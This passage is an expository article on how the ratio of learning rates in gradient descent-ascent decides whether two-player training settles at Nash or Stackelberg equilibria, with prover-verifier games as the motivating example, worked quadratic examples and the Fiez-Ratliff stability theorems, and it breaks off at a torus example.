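# Timescale separation and Stackelberg equilibria in two-player learning

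## Two learners and two kinds of equilibrium

Some machine-learning systems train two models at the same time, with each model's objective depending on what the other does. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. In a prover–verifier game, a capable but untrusted model (the prover) argues for an answer, and a weaker, trusted model (the verifier) decides whether to accept it. Each model improves by taking small steps along a gradient, the direction in which its own objective changes fastest. A single model trained this way lowers its objective until it reaches a local minimum. With two models, each one's updates change the other's objective, so it is much less obvious where the pair will settle, or whether it will settle at all.

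In games where the two players' interests are exactly opposed, the point where training settles can depend on which player learns faster. For example, training may settle at one point if the prover learns ten times as fast as the verifier, and at another if the verifier is the faster learner. If one player learns fast enough relative to the other, the slow player ends up like a leader, who has to commit to a strategy first, and the fast player like a follower, who sees that commitment and plays the best response to it. Stating this precisely requires two definitions of equilibrium and a test for whether training returns to a point after a small push.

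### What the prover and the verifier are for

The prover is meant to supply answers that the verifier could not find alone, with enough supporting argument for the verifier to check them. The verifier is meant to let someone who does not trust the prover rely on the answers that pass. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a powerful system that writes code in an inscrutable way, and a weaker one that could not have written the code but has to judge whether it meets its specification.

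The idea comes from complexity theory. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) brought it to neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* and kept two of its requirements. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to answer "yes" when "yes" is correct. It is sound if no prover can trick it into answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

Trained networks will not meet either requirement perfectly. Hammond and Adam-Day allow some probability of rejecting true claims and some probability of accepting false ones, and require the two to add up to less than 1. For a verifier that ignores the prover and flips a coin, they add up to exactly 1. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, require soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, and in their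 experiments only against a limited set of attacks. Their definition of completeness also requires the helpful prover to get every answer right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this conflates correctness with checkability, since a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on the rest. They define a complete verifier as one that accepts the prover's answer whenever that answer is correct.

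In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single function describes both objectives. In a general-sum game, each player has its own objective, and their interests may partly agree. Anil and colleagues set up a general-sum game. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The two losses are equal when "yes" is correct, so the players collaborate, but their interests conflict when "no" is correct. The discussion below starts with zero-sum games, where the theory is cleanest, even though the motivating example is general-sum.

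### Gradient descent-ascent

Let x stand for the first player's parameters and y for the second player's, and let f(x, y) be a smooth function that the first player tries to make small and the second tries to make large. Gradient descent-ascent is the obvious way to train the pair. At every step both players look at the current f and move:

```
x  ←  x − γ₁ ∂f/∂x
y  ←  y + γ₂ ∂f/∂y
```

The learning rates γ₁ and γ₂ set how far each player moves for a given gradient, and the timescale ratio is τ = γ₂/γ₁. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) points out that when the steps are small, a ratio of 10 is roughly equivalent to the second player taking ten steps for each step by the first.

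A critical point is a pair (x, y) at which both gradients are zero. The updates stop there whatever the learning rates, because any rate times zero is zero. Changing τ therefore cannot create or remove a critical point, but it can change whether training that starts nearby ends up there.

### Testing whether a critical point is stable

A critical point is stable if training returns to it after any small displacement. In practice, training will not stay at an unstable one, because noise will move the players away and they will not come back.

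For small learning rates the sequence of updates follows a nearly smooth path. Measured in units of the first player's rate, the velocity along that path is (−∂f/∂x, τ ∂f/∂y). At the critical point the velocity is zero, and close to it the velocity is approximately a fixed matrix J times the displacement. Replacing the true velocity by this approximation is linearisation, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update direction. Write A for ∂²f/∂x², C for ∂²f/∂y² and B for the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y, all at the critical point. If x and y are single numbers, then

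```
J  =  |  −A   −B  |
      |  τB   τC  |
```

With one variable, J would be a single number λ, and a displacement would change over time like e^(λt), dying out if λ is negative. With more variables, the eigenvalues of J determine whether displacements grow or shrink. An eigenvalue is a number λ such that, for some nonzero displacement, multiplying by J has the same effect as multiplying by λ. If an eigenvalue is complex, the players spiral. Its imaginary part sets how fast they go round, and its real part sets whether the spiral closes in or opens out. The critical point is stable if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive real part.

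Spirals never occur when a single model descends a single smooth function, because the matrix is then symmetric and its eigenvalues are real. Here the off-diagonal entries, −B and τB, have opposite signs, so when one player's move changes the other's gradient, the other's response pushes the first player back.

For f = x² + 2xy − y² with equal rates, A = 2, B = 2 and C = −2 at the origin. The eigenvalues are −2 ± 2i, so the players spiral in to the origin. For f = xy, A and C are zero and the eigenvalues are ±i. Their real part is zero, so the smooth path circles the origin forever, while the actual updates, which take finite steps, drift slowly outwards.

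The first of the test's two approximations replaced the true velocity with a linear one. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, justify this with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which the true paths near the critical point can be continuously deformed onto the linearised ones if no eigenvalue has real part zero. If an eigenvalue does have real part zero, the terms dropped in the linearisation may determine whether the critical point is stable. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) applies a Jacobian test to another learning rule, in which players choose among finitely many actions and learn at unequal rates, and it also leaves the borderline case open.

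The other approximation replaced discrete steps with a smooth path. One update multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 + γ₁λ, so the displacement shrinks if |1 + γ₁λ| is less than 1. When λ has a negative real part, this holds for every small enough γ₁. In the example with eigenvalues −2 ± 2i, γ₁ must be below 0.5. So the discrete updates converge locally if the eigenvalues of J, which depend on the ratio τ, all have negative real parts and γ₁ is small enough.

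(A warning for anyone who checks this against the literature: Fiez and Ratliff differentiate the players' gradients instead of the update direction. Their matrix is −J, and for them a stable point is one where the real parts are all positive.)

### Nash and Stackelberg

Whether a stable point is a good solution to the game depends on how we define a solution, and in particular on whether the players move at the same time or one after the other.

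At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by slightly changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. At a local Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower's strategy is a best response, among nearby strategies, to the leader's, and the leader cannot gain by slightly changing its strategy, given that the follower will respond to the change. In zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues call this a local minimax point.

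The function f(x, y) = sin(x + y) shows how much the order of play can matter. If x commits first, y can always bring the sum to π/2 and secure a value of 1, but if y commits first, x can always secure −1. The classical minimax theorem rules out such a gap when f is convex in x and concave in y, but neural networks rarely give an f of that shape. Jin and colleagues use the same function to show that a game may have no local Nash equilibrium. At every critical point, f curves the same way in x as in y, so one player can always do better by moving away.

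Both equilibria have versions defined by derivatives. The Nash version applies the second-derivative test from calculus to each player separately. A point is a differential Nash equilibrium if both gradients are zero, f curves upwards in x (A > 0), and f curves downwards in y (C < 0). The first player is then at a strict minimum and the second at a strict maximum.

For Stackelberg the follower's test is the same, but the leader's curvature has to include the follower's response. Let r(x) be the follower's best response near the critical point. Since the follower is at a maximum, ∂f/∂y = 0 all along the curve y = r(x). Differentiating that equation with respect to x gives B + C r′ = 0, so the response moves at the rate r′ = −B/C. The leader is in effect minimising φ(x) = f(x, r(x)). Its slope is ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y) r′, and the second term drops out because ∂f/∂y is zero along the curve. Differentiating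 once more gives

```
φ″  =  A + B r′  =  A − B²/C
```

This quantity is the Schur complement, a standard object in linear algebra that appears whenever one eliminates some of the variables from a system. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a point where it is positive, the follower is at a strict maximum and both gradients are zero. Next to each other, the conditions are:

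| | Gradients | Follower (y) | Leader (x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential Nash | both zero | C < 0 | A > 0 |
| Differential Stackelberg | both zero | C < 0 | A − B²/C > 0 |

A, B and C become matrices when there are many parameters. The Schur complement is then A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ, and "positive" means that the function curves upwards in every direction.

Since C is negative, −B²/C is at least zero, so A − B²/C is positive whenever A is. Every differential Nash equilibrium is therefore also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) proved this for stable Nash points in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, at about the same time as Jin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for local minimax points.

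The converse fails. Jin and colleagues give the counterexample f = −x² + 5xy − y², which has a critical point at the origin. Here A = −2, so if the follower stayed at y = 0, the leader could lower f by moving in either direction. The origin is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. But the follower's best response to x is y = 5x/2, and substituting this into f gives φ(x) = 21x²/4, which has its minimum at zero. The leader cannot lower f by moving once the follower responds, so the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The Schur complement, −2 + 25/2 = 21/2, is the curvature of φ.

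Gradient training does reach such points. Fiez and colleagues ran it with equal learning rates on a two-variable zero-sum game, and from several starting positions it converged to critical points that were differential Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria. Someone who accepted only Nash equilibria would have classed these runs as failures.

Some local equilibria do not meet the strict derivative conditions. For sin(x + y), every point on the line x + y = π/2 is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with x as leader, but the Schur complement there is zero, so none is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff note that in almost all zero-sum games, every local equilibrium meets the strict conditions.

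The restriction to nearby strategies is a more serious limitation. Jin and colleagues give the function f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y kept between −2π and 2π. Its global Stackelberg equilibria are at x = 0 and y = ±π, and neither is a critical point. At (0, π) the leader's gradient pushes it towards negative x. That move is bad for the leader because an unrestricted follower would jump to −π, but a follower that climbs a gradient cannot make the jump. Gradient training can come to rest only at critical points, so here it cannot settle on a solution of the full game.

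In a general-sum game the leader and the follower have separate costs, f₁ and f₂, which changes the leader's condition. The total derivative of the leader's cost, which includes the effect of the follower's response, is ∂f₁/∂x + (∂f₁/∂y) r′(x), where r is now the response that minimises f₂. Fiez and colleagues define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium as a point where this total derivative is zero, the corresponding curvature is positive, and the follower is at a strict optimum of its own cost. When the follower is at its optimum, the second term vanishes in a zero-sum game but usually remains in a general-sum game, because a change in the follower's action can still raise or lower the leader's cost even when it cannot improve the follower's own.

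### The slower learner is the candidate leader

By convention the first player, x, is the intended leader, so τ is large when the follower learns faster. The leader learns slowly so that the follower has time to climb almost to r(x) before the leader has moved noticeably. The leader then computes its gradient against an opponent that has already responded, and in a zero-sum game that gradient is close to the slope of φ. In the learning rule of Fiez and colleagues, the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's shrinks to zero. For a verifier that is meant to lead, τ is the prover's learning rate divided by the verifier's.

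The slow player is only a candidate for leader, though. The conditions for either kind of equilibrium do not depend on the ratio τ, but τ multiplies the whole second row of J, so changing τ can change the stability of a critical point without moving the point.

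## How the ratio of learning rates decides which points are stable

When each player has a single parameter, one can do the stability test by hand and see exactly what the ratio τ changes. This case includes most of the behavior of larger zero-sum games, except for a kind of stable point that requires a player to have more than one parameter.

### One parameter for each player

Write a for A, the curvature of f in x, and b for B, the cross derivative. Write d for −C, which is minus the curvature in y. With these signs, a differential Nash equilibrium has a and d both positive. The matrix J becomes

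```
J  =  |  −a    −b  |
      |  τb   −τd  |
```

The two eigenvalues of J add up to its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and multiply to its determinant:

```
λ₁ + λ₂  =  −(a + τd)
λ₁ λ₂    =  τ(ad + b²)
```

If the eigenvalues are real, both are negative exactly when their sum is negative and their product is positive. If they are complex, they have the form p + qi and p − qi. Their product p² + q² is then always positive, and their sum is 2p, so the sign of the sum settles the matter. Either way, the critical point is stable when

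```
a + τd  >  0      and      ad + b²  >  0
```

The ratio τ scales the whole determinant without changing its sign. If ad + b² is negative, one eigenvalue is positive at every τ, so no choice of learning rates makes the point stable. In the trace, τ multiplies only one of the two terms, so when a and d have opposite signs, the sign of the trace depends on τ.

Both conditions have a geometric meaning. As training moves a small patch of starting positions around the critical point, the patch loses area at the rate a + τd. The first player contributes a, and the second contributes τd because it moves τ times as fast. The other quantity, ad + b², is minus the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives of f. It is positive exactly when f has a saddle at the point, curving upwards in some directions and downwards in others. So two players with one parameter each can settle only at saddles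 of f, and whether they settle at a particular saddle depends on its orientation relative to the players' axes.

Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) show in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that rotating a saddle can change whether it is stable. Their function f = x²/2 − y²/8 has a Nash equilibrium at the origin, and training with equal rates converges to it. Rotating the surface by 60 degrees keeps the saddle's shape and leaves ad + b² at 1/4, but the origin is no longer a Nash equilibrium and training with equal rates moves away from it. After the rotation, a = 1/16 and d = −11/16, so the first condition requires τ to be below 1/11. The origin would therefore be stable again if x learned more than eleven times as fast as y.

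The signs of a and d also say what kind of equilibrium the point is. If d is positive, dividing ad + b² by d gives a + b²/d, which is the Schur complement A − B²/C from the definition of a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. If a is positive, dividing by a gives d + b²/a, the corresponding quantity when y leads and x follows. For a saddle, where ad + b² is positive, there are four cases:

| a | d | Type of point | Stable when |
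| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | positive | Nash, and Stackelberg under either order | always |
| negative | positive | Stackelberg with x leading | τ > −a/d |
| positive | negative | Stackelberg with y leading | τ < −a/d |
| negative | negative | not an equilibrium | never |

Therefore, when each player has one parameter, every point that passes the stability test is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium for at least one choice of leader.

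### Two games with opposite leaders

Example A is f = −x² + 3xy − y²/2. At the origin, a = −2, b = 3 and d = 1. As in the counterexample from Jin and colleagues, the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium with x as leader but not a Nash equilibrium. The follower's best response is y = 3x, which gives φ(x) = 7x²/2. The product condition holds because ad + b² = 7. The other condition is τ − 2 > 0, so the origin is stable only if y learns more than twice as fast as x.

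The velocities, 2x − 3y for the first player and τ(3x − y) for the second, show why. Suppose x is slightly positive and y is zero. The term 2x pushes the first player away from the origin. Meanwhile, the second player climbs towards 3x, and as y grows, the term −3y pushes x back, so the pair circles the origin. On each circuit, the 2x term increases the displacement and the −τy term reduces it. The circuits grow if τ is below 2 and shrink if it is above 2.

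Example B is f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, with a = 2, b = 2 and d = −1. Here ad + b² = 2, and the first condition becomes 2 − τ > 0, so the origin is stable only for τ below 2. It cannot be a Stackelberg equilibrium with x leading, because f has a local minimum in y there and the second player is trying to maximise f. But if y commits first, the best response of x is x = −y, and f becomes −y²/2, which has its maximum at zero, so the origin is the Stackelberg equilibrium when y leads.

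Solving λ² + (a + τd)λ + τ(ad + b²) = 0 gives the eigenvalues at two ratios:

| | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example A (x leads) | 0.5 ± 2.6i, unstable | −1 ± 5.2i, stable |
| Example B (y leads) | −0.5 ± 1.3i, stable | 1 ± 2.6i, unstable |

In Example A, each turn of the spiral multiplies the displacement by about 3.3 at equal rates and by about 0.3 at τ = 4. In Example B, each turn multiplies it by about 0.09 at equal rates and by almost 11 at τ = 4.

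Both players just follow their own gradients, so their relative speed is the only thing in the updates that distinguishes the leader from the follower. One game can have critical points of both kinds. In such a game, raising τ past 2 could destabilize the point where training used to settle and make another point stable.

Settling under the wrong order can be a serious failure. Suppose a verifier (x) and a prover (y) play a zero-sum game, and training settles at a point like the one in Example B. The verifier would look good against a prover whose reply is locally the worst for the prover itself. Almost any small change to the prover's strategy would make the verifier do worse, so the verifier's success would be little evidence of how it handles a prover that is trying to beat it.

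The threshold need not be at equal speeds, though. In both mixed rows of the first table, a point is stable only if the follower's learning rate divided by the leader's exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the size of the leader's wrong-way curvature divided by the size of the follower's right-way curvature. It is 2 in Example A and 1/2 in Example B, so in Example B y can learn almost twice as fast as x and still end up as the leader. Learning more slowly makes a player more likely to lead, but how slow it has to be depends on the game.

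The players in Example A still spiral at τ = 4. If the follower always played its exact best response, they would instead move along the line y = 3x into the origin without spiraling. As τ increases, the origin therefore becomes stable well before it is accurate to treat the follower as responding instantly.

### What was known at equal rates

Two groups independently worked out much of the case τ = 1 while studying whether gradient training finds Nash equilibria. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, and Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, both proved that every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable. Daskalakis and Panageas also showed why the strict conditions in the definition of a differential Nash equilibrium matter. For f = xy, the origin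 is a local Nash equilibrium but not a differential one, and training drifts away from it. With learning rate α, every update multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α².

Both groups also found that the converse fails. Daskalakis and Panageas give the example f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, where a = −1/4, b = 0.6 and d = 1. The eigenvalues at equal rates are −0.2 and −0.55, so the origin is stable, even though the first player could lower f by moving alone. By the scalar conditions, the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium with x leading. It is stable at equal rates (τ = 1) because the leader's negative curvature is small, which puts the threshold at τ = 1/4.

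Mazumdar and colleagues gave a family of examples, f = ax²/2 + bxy + cy²/2 with a > c > 0 and b² > ac. Here d = −c is negative, so y is at a local minimum of its own objective, but the origin is stable when the learning rates are equal. Example B belongs to this family, and in every member the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium with y leading.

Gradient descent-ascent can reach such points in practice. Daskalakis and Panageas ran it from 10,000 random starting positions on a polynomial game with one parameter per player. About 78% of the runs reached a Nash equilibrium, 19% reached a stable point that was not a Nash equilibrium, and the remaining 3% did not converge. Since each player had one parameter, the point that attracted the 19% must be a Stackelberg equilibrium with one player or the other as leader. No run converged to an unstable point. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper,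 which shows that the set of starting positions leading to unstable critical points has volume zero if the learning rate is small enough. Mazumdar and colleagues proved a similar result for players with different learning rates.

In the zero-sum family studied by Mazumdar and colleagues, every stable point that is not a Nash equilibrium is still a sensible outcome of a game in which y commits first. They regard convergence to such points as undesirable, because at least one player could do better by moving alone, and they suspect that some of the points are artefacts of the algorithm. For this family, that judgement is too harsh, or at least incomplete, unless the designer wanted x to lead. In that case, the remedy is to change the ratio of learning rates.

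With equal learning rates, training can also fail to converge to points that the designer wants. The origin in Example A is a Stackelberg equilibrium with x leading, but at τ = 1 training moves away from it.

### Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio

Raising τ to make points like Example B unstable does not also make Nash equilibria unstable. With one parameter per player, this is because a + τd and ad + b² are positive for every positive τ if a and d are both positive.

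The same holds with any number of parameters. A and B are then matrices, and so is D = −C. At a differential Nash equilibrium, xᵀAx and yᵀDy are positive for all nonzero displacements x and y. Now measure the distance from the equilibrium in a way that discounts the fast player, by V = |x|² + |y|²/τ. Under the linearised training path it changes at the rate

```
dV/dt  =  2xᵀ(−Ax − By)  +  (2/τ) yᵀ(τBᵀx − τDy)
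       =  −2xᵀAx − 2yᵀDy
```

The two terms with B cancel because the interaction adds as much to one player's distance as it takes from the other's. Both remaining terms decrease V, so the distance shrinks steadily for every τ. Jin and colleagues used essentially this argument to extend the equal-rate result to all ratios. They rescale the parameters to make the interaction terms exactly antisymmetric, so those terms contribute nothing to the real parts of the eigenvalues.

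Fiez and Ratliff give another proof, which reduces the problem to the scalar case. The curvature of f along one direction for each player gives a two-by-two matrix of the same form as before, with its own a, b and d. The eigenvalues of these matrices, over all pairs of (possibly complex) directions, form the quadratic numerical range. A theorem guarantees that this set contains every eigenvalue of J. At a differential Nash equilibrium, a and d are positive for every pair of directions, so all the two-by-two matrices are stable, and therefore so is J.

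The cancellation in the first proof works only if the interaction terms are exactly opposite, as they are in zero-sum games. In general-sum games with several parameters per player, changing the learning rates can make a stable Nash equilibrium unstable, as Chasnov and colleagues note.

### A stable point under neither order of play

With more parameters, a game can mix the two orders. *Local Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent Ascent with Finite Timescale Separation* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2021), the conference version of their paper, gives two examples in which each player has two parameters. In both, f is multiplied by a constant v. Changing v has the same effect as scaling both learning rates by the same factor, so it does not affect which ratios give stability, and we can choose v to simplify the formulas.

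Their Example 1, with v = 2, is

```
f  =  −x₁² − 2x₁y₁ − y₁²/2   +   x₂²/2 + x₂y₂ − y₂²
```

No term links the parameters with subscript 1 to those with subscript 2, so the game consists of two independent scalar games, and the eigenvalues of J are those of both games. In the first game a = −2, b = −2 and d = 1, so the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium with x leading, and it is stable for τ above 2. In the second a = 1, b = 1 and d = 2, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium and is stable at every ratio. In the combined game, the origin is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium with x leading, stable for τ above 2. At equal rates the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.3i and −1.5 ± 0.9i, and the positive real part of the first pair makes the origin unstable.

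Example 2 is more troubling. With v = 4 it is

```
f  =  x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2   −   x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²
```

Jin and colleagues had already used the same function. Its first three terms are Example B. In the other three, a = −1, b = 2 and d = 2, so the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium of that part with x leading. If x leads in the combined game, an equilibrium requires y to be at a maximum in both of its parameters, but f curves upwards in y₁. If y leads, an equilibrium requires x to be at a minimum in both of its parameters, but f curves downwards in x₂. The origin is therefore not an equilibrium under either order. It would be one only if y led in the first part of the game and x led in the second.

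The eigenvalues are

```
½ ( τ − 2   ±  √(τ² − 12τ + 4) )        from the first half
½ ( 1 − 2τ  ±  √(4τ² − 12τ + 1) )       from the second half
```

For each pair, the square root is either imaginary or smaller in size than the term in front of it. The signs of the real parts are therefore the signs of τ − 2 and 1 − 2τ. The first half is stable for τ below 2, the second for τ above 1/2, and the whole point for τ between 1/2 and 2. Three ratios show the window opening and closing:

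| τ | First half (y leads) | Second half (x leads) | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | −0.4 and −1.4 | 0.25 ± 0.7i | unstable |
| 1 | −0.5 ± 1.3i | −0.5 ± 1.3i | stable |
| 4 | 1 ± 2.6i | −1.4 and −5.6 | unstable |

Equal learning rates, the obvious default, fall inside the window. Mazumdar and colleagues' objection to stable points that are not Nash equilibria is fully justified here, because the point is not a solution under any order of play. A large ratio in either direction makes the point unstable, because a clear difference in speed makes the same player the follower in both halves, and one half is unstable with that player following.

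Fiez and Ratliff show the same effect in a non-quadratic polynomial game with more than one critical point. The game has the same linearised behaviour at the origin, and it also has two differential Nash equilibria elsewhere. At equal rates all three points are stable, so a run that starts close enough to the origin can end there, even though the origin is not a meaningful solution. Once τ exceeds 2, the origin is unstable and only the two Nash equilibria remain stable.

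No single ratio is large enough for every game. Replacing y by y/√k throughout Example 2, for any k > 0, divides b by √k and d by k. This multiplies every threshold −a/d by k, so the meaningless point is now stable for τ between k/2 and 2k. For any ratio τ = k fixed in advance, there is therefore a game in which training settles at a point that is not an equilibrium for either order of play. The same substitution in Example A raises its threshold to 2k, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is unstable at τ = k. Jin and colleagues proved both facts with functions of this kind. To give a guarantee, one therefore has to fix the game first and then determine whether some finite ratio is large enough for it.

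## The theorems on convergence to Stackelberg equilibria

For any one game, every differential Stackelberg equilibrium is stable at all ratios above some finite threshold. This follows from how the eigenvalues of J behave as τ tends to infinity.

### An infinitely fast follower

With one parameter per player, the two eigenvalues add up to −(a + τd) and multiply to τ(ad + b²). When τ is very large, the sum is close to −τd, so the fast eigenvalue must be close to −τd, where d is the follower's curvature. Dividing the product by −τd shows that the slow eigenvalue is close to −(a + b²/d), which is minus the Schur complement and does not depend on τ.

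In Example A (f = −x² + 3xy − y²/2) the Schur complement is 7 and d is 1, so the eigenvalues should approach −7 and −τ:

| τ | Eigenvalues |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | −1 ± 5.2i |
| 32 | −14 and −16 |
| 100 | −7.8 and −90.2 |
| 1000 | −7.06 and −990.9 |

As τ increases, the spiral disappears just below τ = 32, and the two eigenvalues then move apart. The fast one describes the follower climbing to y = 3x while the leader barely moves. The slow one describes the leader descending φ(x) = 7x²/2, whose curvature is 7, while the follower stays close to y = 3x.

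With many parameters the same separation appears once we measure the follower's position by its lag, z = y − r(x), the gap between where it is and its best response. Near the critical point r(x) = Kx with K = −C⁻¹Bᵀ. Writing S for the Schur complement A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ, the linearised velocities become

```
dx/dt  =  −S x  −  B z
dz/dt  =  K S x  +  (τC + K B) z
```

Without the term KSx, the lag would evolve on its own, and the eigenvalues would be those of −S and those of τC + KB. The term does not grow with τ, and a correction to K of size about 1/τ removes it exactly. So as τ goes to infinity, one eigenvalue for each of the leader's parameters approaches an eigenvalue of −S. The others grow in proportion to τ, each at a rate set by an eigenvalue of C. For large enough τ, all the eigenvalues are negative exactly when S is positive and C is negative, which are the conditions for a differential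 Stackelberg equilibrium.

Jin and colleagues proved that, under gradient descent-ascent, every differential Stackelberg equilibrium is stable at all sufficiently large ratios. Conversely, a critical point that is stable at arbitrarily large ratios is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium unless C has a zero eigenvalue there. Since training with an infinite ratio is impossible, they suggest thinking of the limit as training in which the ratio rises very slowly and without bound.

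Control engineers have long studied this split in singularly perturbed systems, where some quantities change much faster than others. In a robot arm, for example, the electrical states change much faster than the mechanical ones. Fiez and Ratliff trace the result on the eigenvalues to a 1961 paper by Klimushchev and Krasovskii.

### A finite ratio for each critical point

Fiez and Ratliff replaced the limit with finite ratios. Their theorems concern a critical point of a zero-sum game where f has continuous second derivatives and neither C nor S has a zero eigenvalue:

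- There is a finite τ* such that the point is stable for every τ above τ* if and only if it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.
- If the point is stable at equal rates but is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, there is a finite τ₀ such that it is unstable for every τ above τ₀.

The conference version of the paper drops the condition about equal rates from the second theorem. If a game has finitely many critical points and they all meet the assumptions, then whenever the ratio is above the largest of their thresholds, the stable points are exactly the differential Stackelberg equilibria with x as leader.

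Both theorems follow from a short calculation with the function

```
W(x, y)  =  2φ(x) − f(x, y)  =  φ(x) + [ φ(x) − f(x, y) ]
```

Here φ(x) = f(x, r(x)) as before, and r(x) is the solution of ∂f/∂y = 0 near the critical point. (If the follower is not at a maximum, r(x) is no longer a best response, but the calculation still works.) At a follower's maximum, W is the leader's objective plus the amount by which the follower falls short of its best. The leader moves at −∂f/∂x and the follower at τ ∂f/∂y, so W changes at the rate

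```
dW/dt  =  |∂f/∂x − φ′|²  −  |φ′|²  −  τ |∂f/∂y|²
```

Only the first term, the squared error in the leader's gradient caused by the follower's lag, can raise W. For the quadratic approximation of f at the critical point, ∂f/∂x − φ′ is Bz and ∂f/∂y is Cz. The first term is therefore at most ρ² |∂f/∂y|², where ρ is the greatest rate at which r(x) changes with x. If τ is larger than ρ², W falls everywhere except at the critical point.

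In the same approximation, W is ½xᵀSx − ½zᵀCz. At a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, W has a strict minimum, so the players return to the equilibrium as W falls. At any other point that meets the assumptions, there is a direction in which W is lower than at the point itself. Players displaced in that direction cannot return, because W would have to rise.

So a finite ratio is enough, and ρ² works, though it is usually larger than necessary. In Example A, the best response is y = 3x, which gives ρ² = 9, while the threshold is 2. Fiez and Ratliff prove the instability theorem with a family of quadratic functions of this type. Their τ₀ depends on which function one picks, and they leave open how to find the exact ratio at which a bad point becomes unstable.

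Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge in the conference version that the existence of a finite threshold already follows from the theory of singularly perturbed systems, and also from the proof by Jin and colleagues. Once the eigenvalues are close enough to their limits, their signs can no longer change. But that argument gives no useful idea of how large τ has to be. Fiez and Ratliff's own contribution is a formula for the exact τ*.

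### The guard map

To find τ*, Fiez and Ratliff borrow a tool from control theory, the guard map. This is a function that reaches zero when an eigenvalue reaches the boundary of stability and is nonzero as long as every eigenvalue is on the stable side. Theirs adds the eigenvalues of J in pairs, including each eigenvalue to itself, and multiplies all the sums:

```
ν(τ)  =  product of (λᵢ + λⱼ) over all pairs i ≤ j
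```

When every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so does the sum of any two, and the product of these sums cannot be zero. The product becomes zero when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. If that eigenvalue is zero, its sum with itself is zero. Otherwise, it belongs to a conjugate pair qi and −qi, whose sum is zero.

Nobody has to compute the eigenvalues to evaluate ν. The sums λᵢ + λⱼ are themselves the eigenvalues of a larger matrix, which one builds by arranging the entries of J in a fixed pattern. So ν(τ) is the determinant of that matrix, and it is a polynomial in τ. With one parameter per player the sums are 2λ₁, 2λ₂ and λ₁ + λ₂, which gives

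```
ν(τ)  =  −4τ (ad + b²)(a + τd)
```

At a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, the only positive root is −a/d, the threshold found earlier by hand.

In larger games the polynomial factorises into a power of τ, determinants that depend only on C and S, and det(τI − Q), where Q is a matrix computed from A, B and C. At a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, all the factors except det(τI − Q) are nonzero for every positive τ, so an eigenvalue of J can reach the boundary only when τ equals an eigenvalue of Q. The threshold τ* is the largest positive real eigenvalue of Q, or zero if Q has none. The equilibrium is stable for very large τ, and no eigenvalue of J can reach the boundary while τ is above τ*, so the equilibrium is stable for every τ above τ*.

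Their Example 1, the game made of two independent halves, is small enough to check in full. The eigenvalues of J solve

```
λ² + (τ − 2)λ + 2τ  =  0         from the first half
λ² + (2τ + 1)λ + 3τ  =  0        from the second half
```

Four eigenvalues make ten sums, and multiplying them gives

```
ν(τ)  =  96 τ³ (τ − 2)(2τ + 1)(21τ² − 18τ + 4)
```

The quadratic factor comes from sums that mix the two halves, and it has no real roots. Q is a four-by-four matrix with eigenvalues 2, −1/2 and 0.43 ± 0.08i, so τ* = 2, as the direct calculation found. (The paper gives v/4 for the second entry of the Schur complement in this example. By its own definition the entry is 3v/4, which is 3/2 for the v = 2 used here. The conclusion is unaffected.)

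Fiez and Ratliff also simulated the game. The players circled the equilibrium without getting closer at τ = 2, but converged to it at values of τ from 2.5 to 10.

### From smooth paths to discrete updates

For discrete updates, the leader's learning rate γ₁ must also be below 2|Re λ|/|λ|² for every eigenvalue λ of J. In Example A, this limit is about 0.07 at τ = 4 and about 0.02 at τ = 100. If γ₁ is small enough for the ratio in use, the equivalence still holds, so gradient descent-ascent converges locally to a non-degenerate critical point at every ratio above some finite τ* if and only if the point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff extend the convergence result to noisy gradients with shrinking learning rates.

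### Where training starts, and what one can know in advance

Everything so far is local, and the displacements from which training returns might be very small indeed.

A game on a torus, where each player chooses an angle, gives some idea of what local results leave undetermined. Fiez and Ratliff use

```
f  =  −0.15 cos x + cos(x − y) + 0.15 cos y
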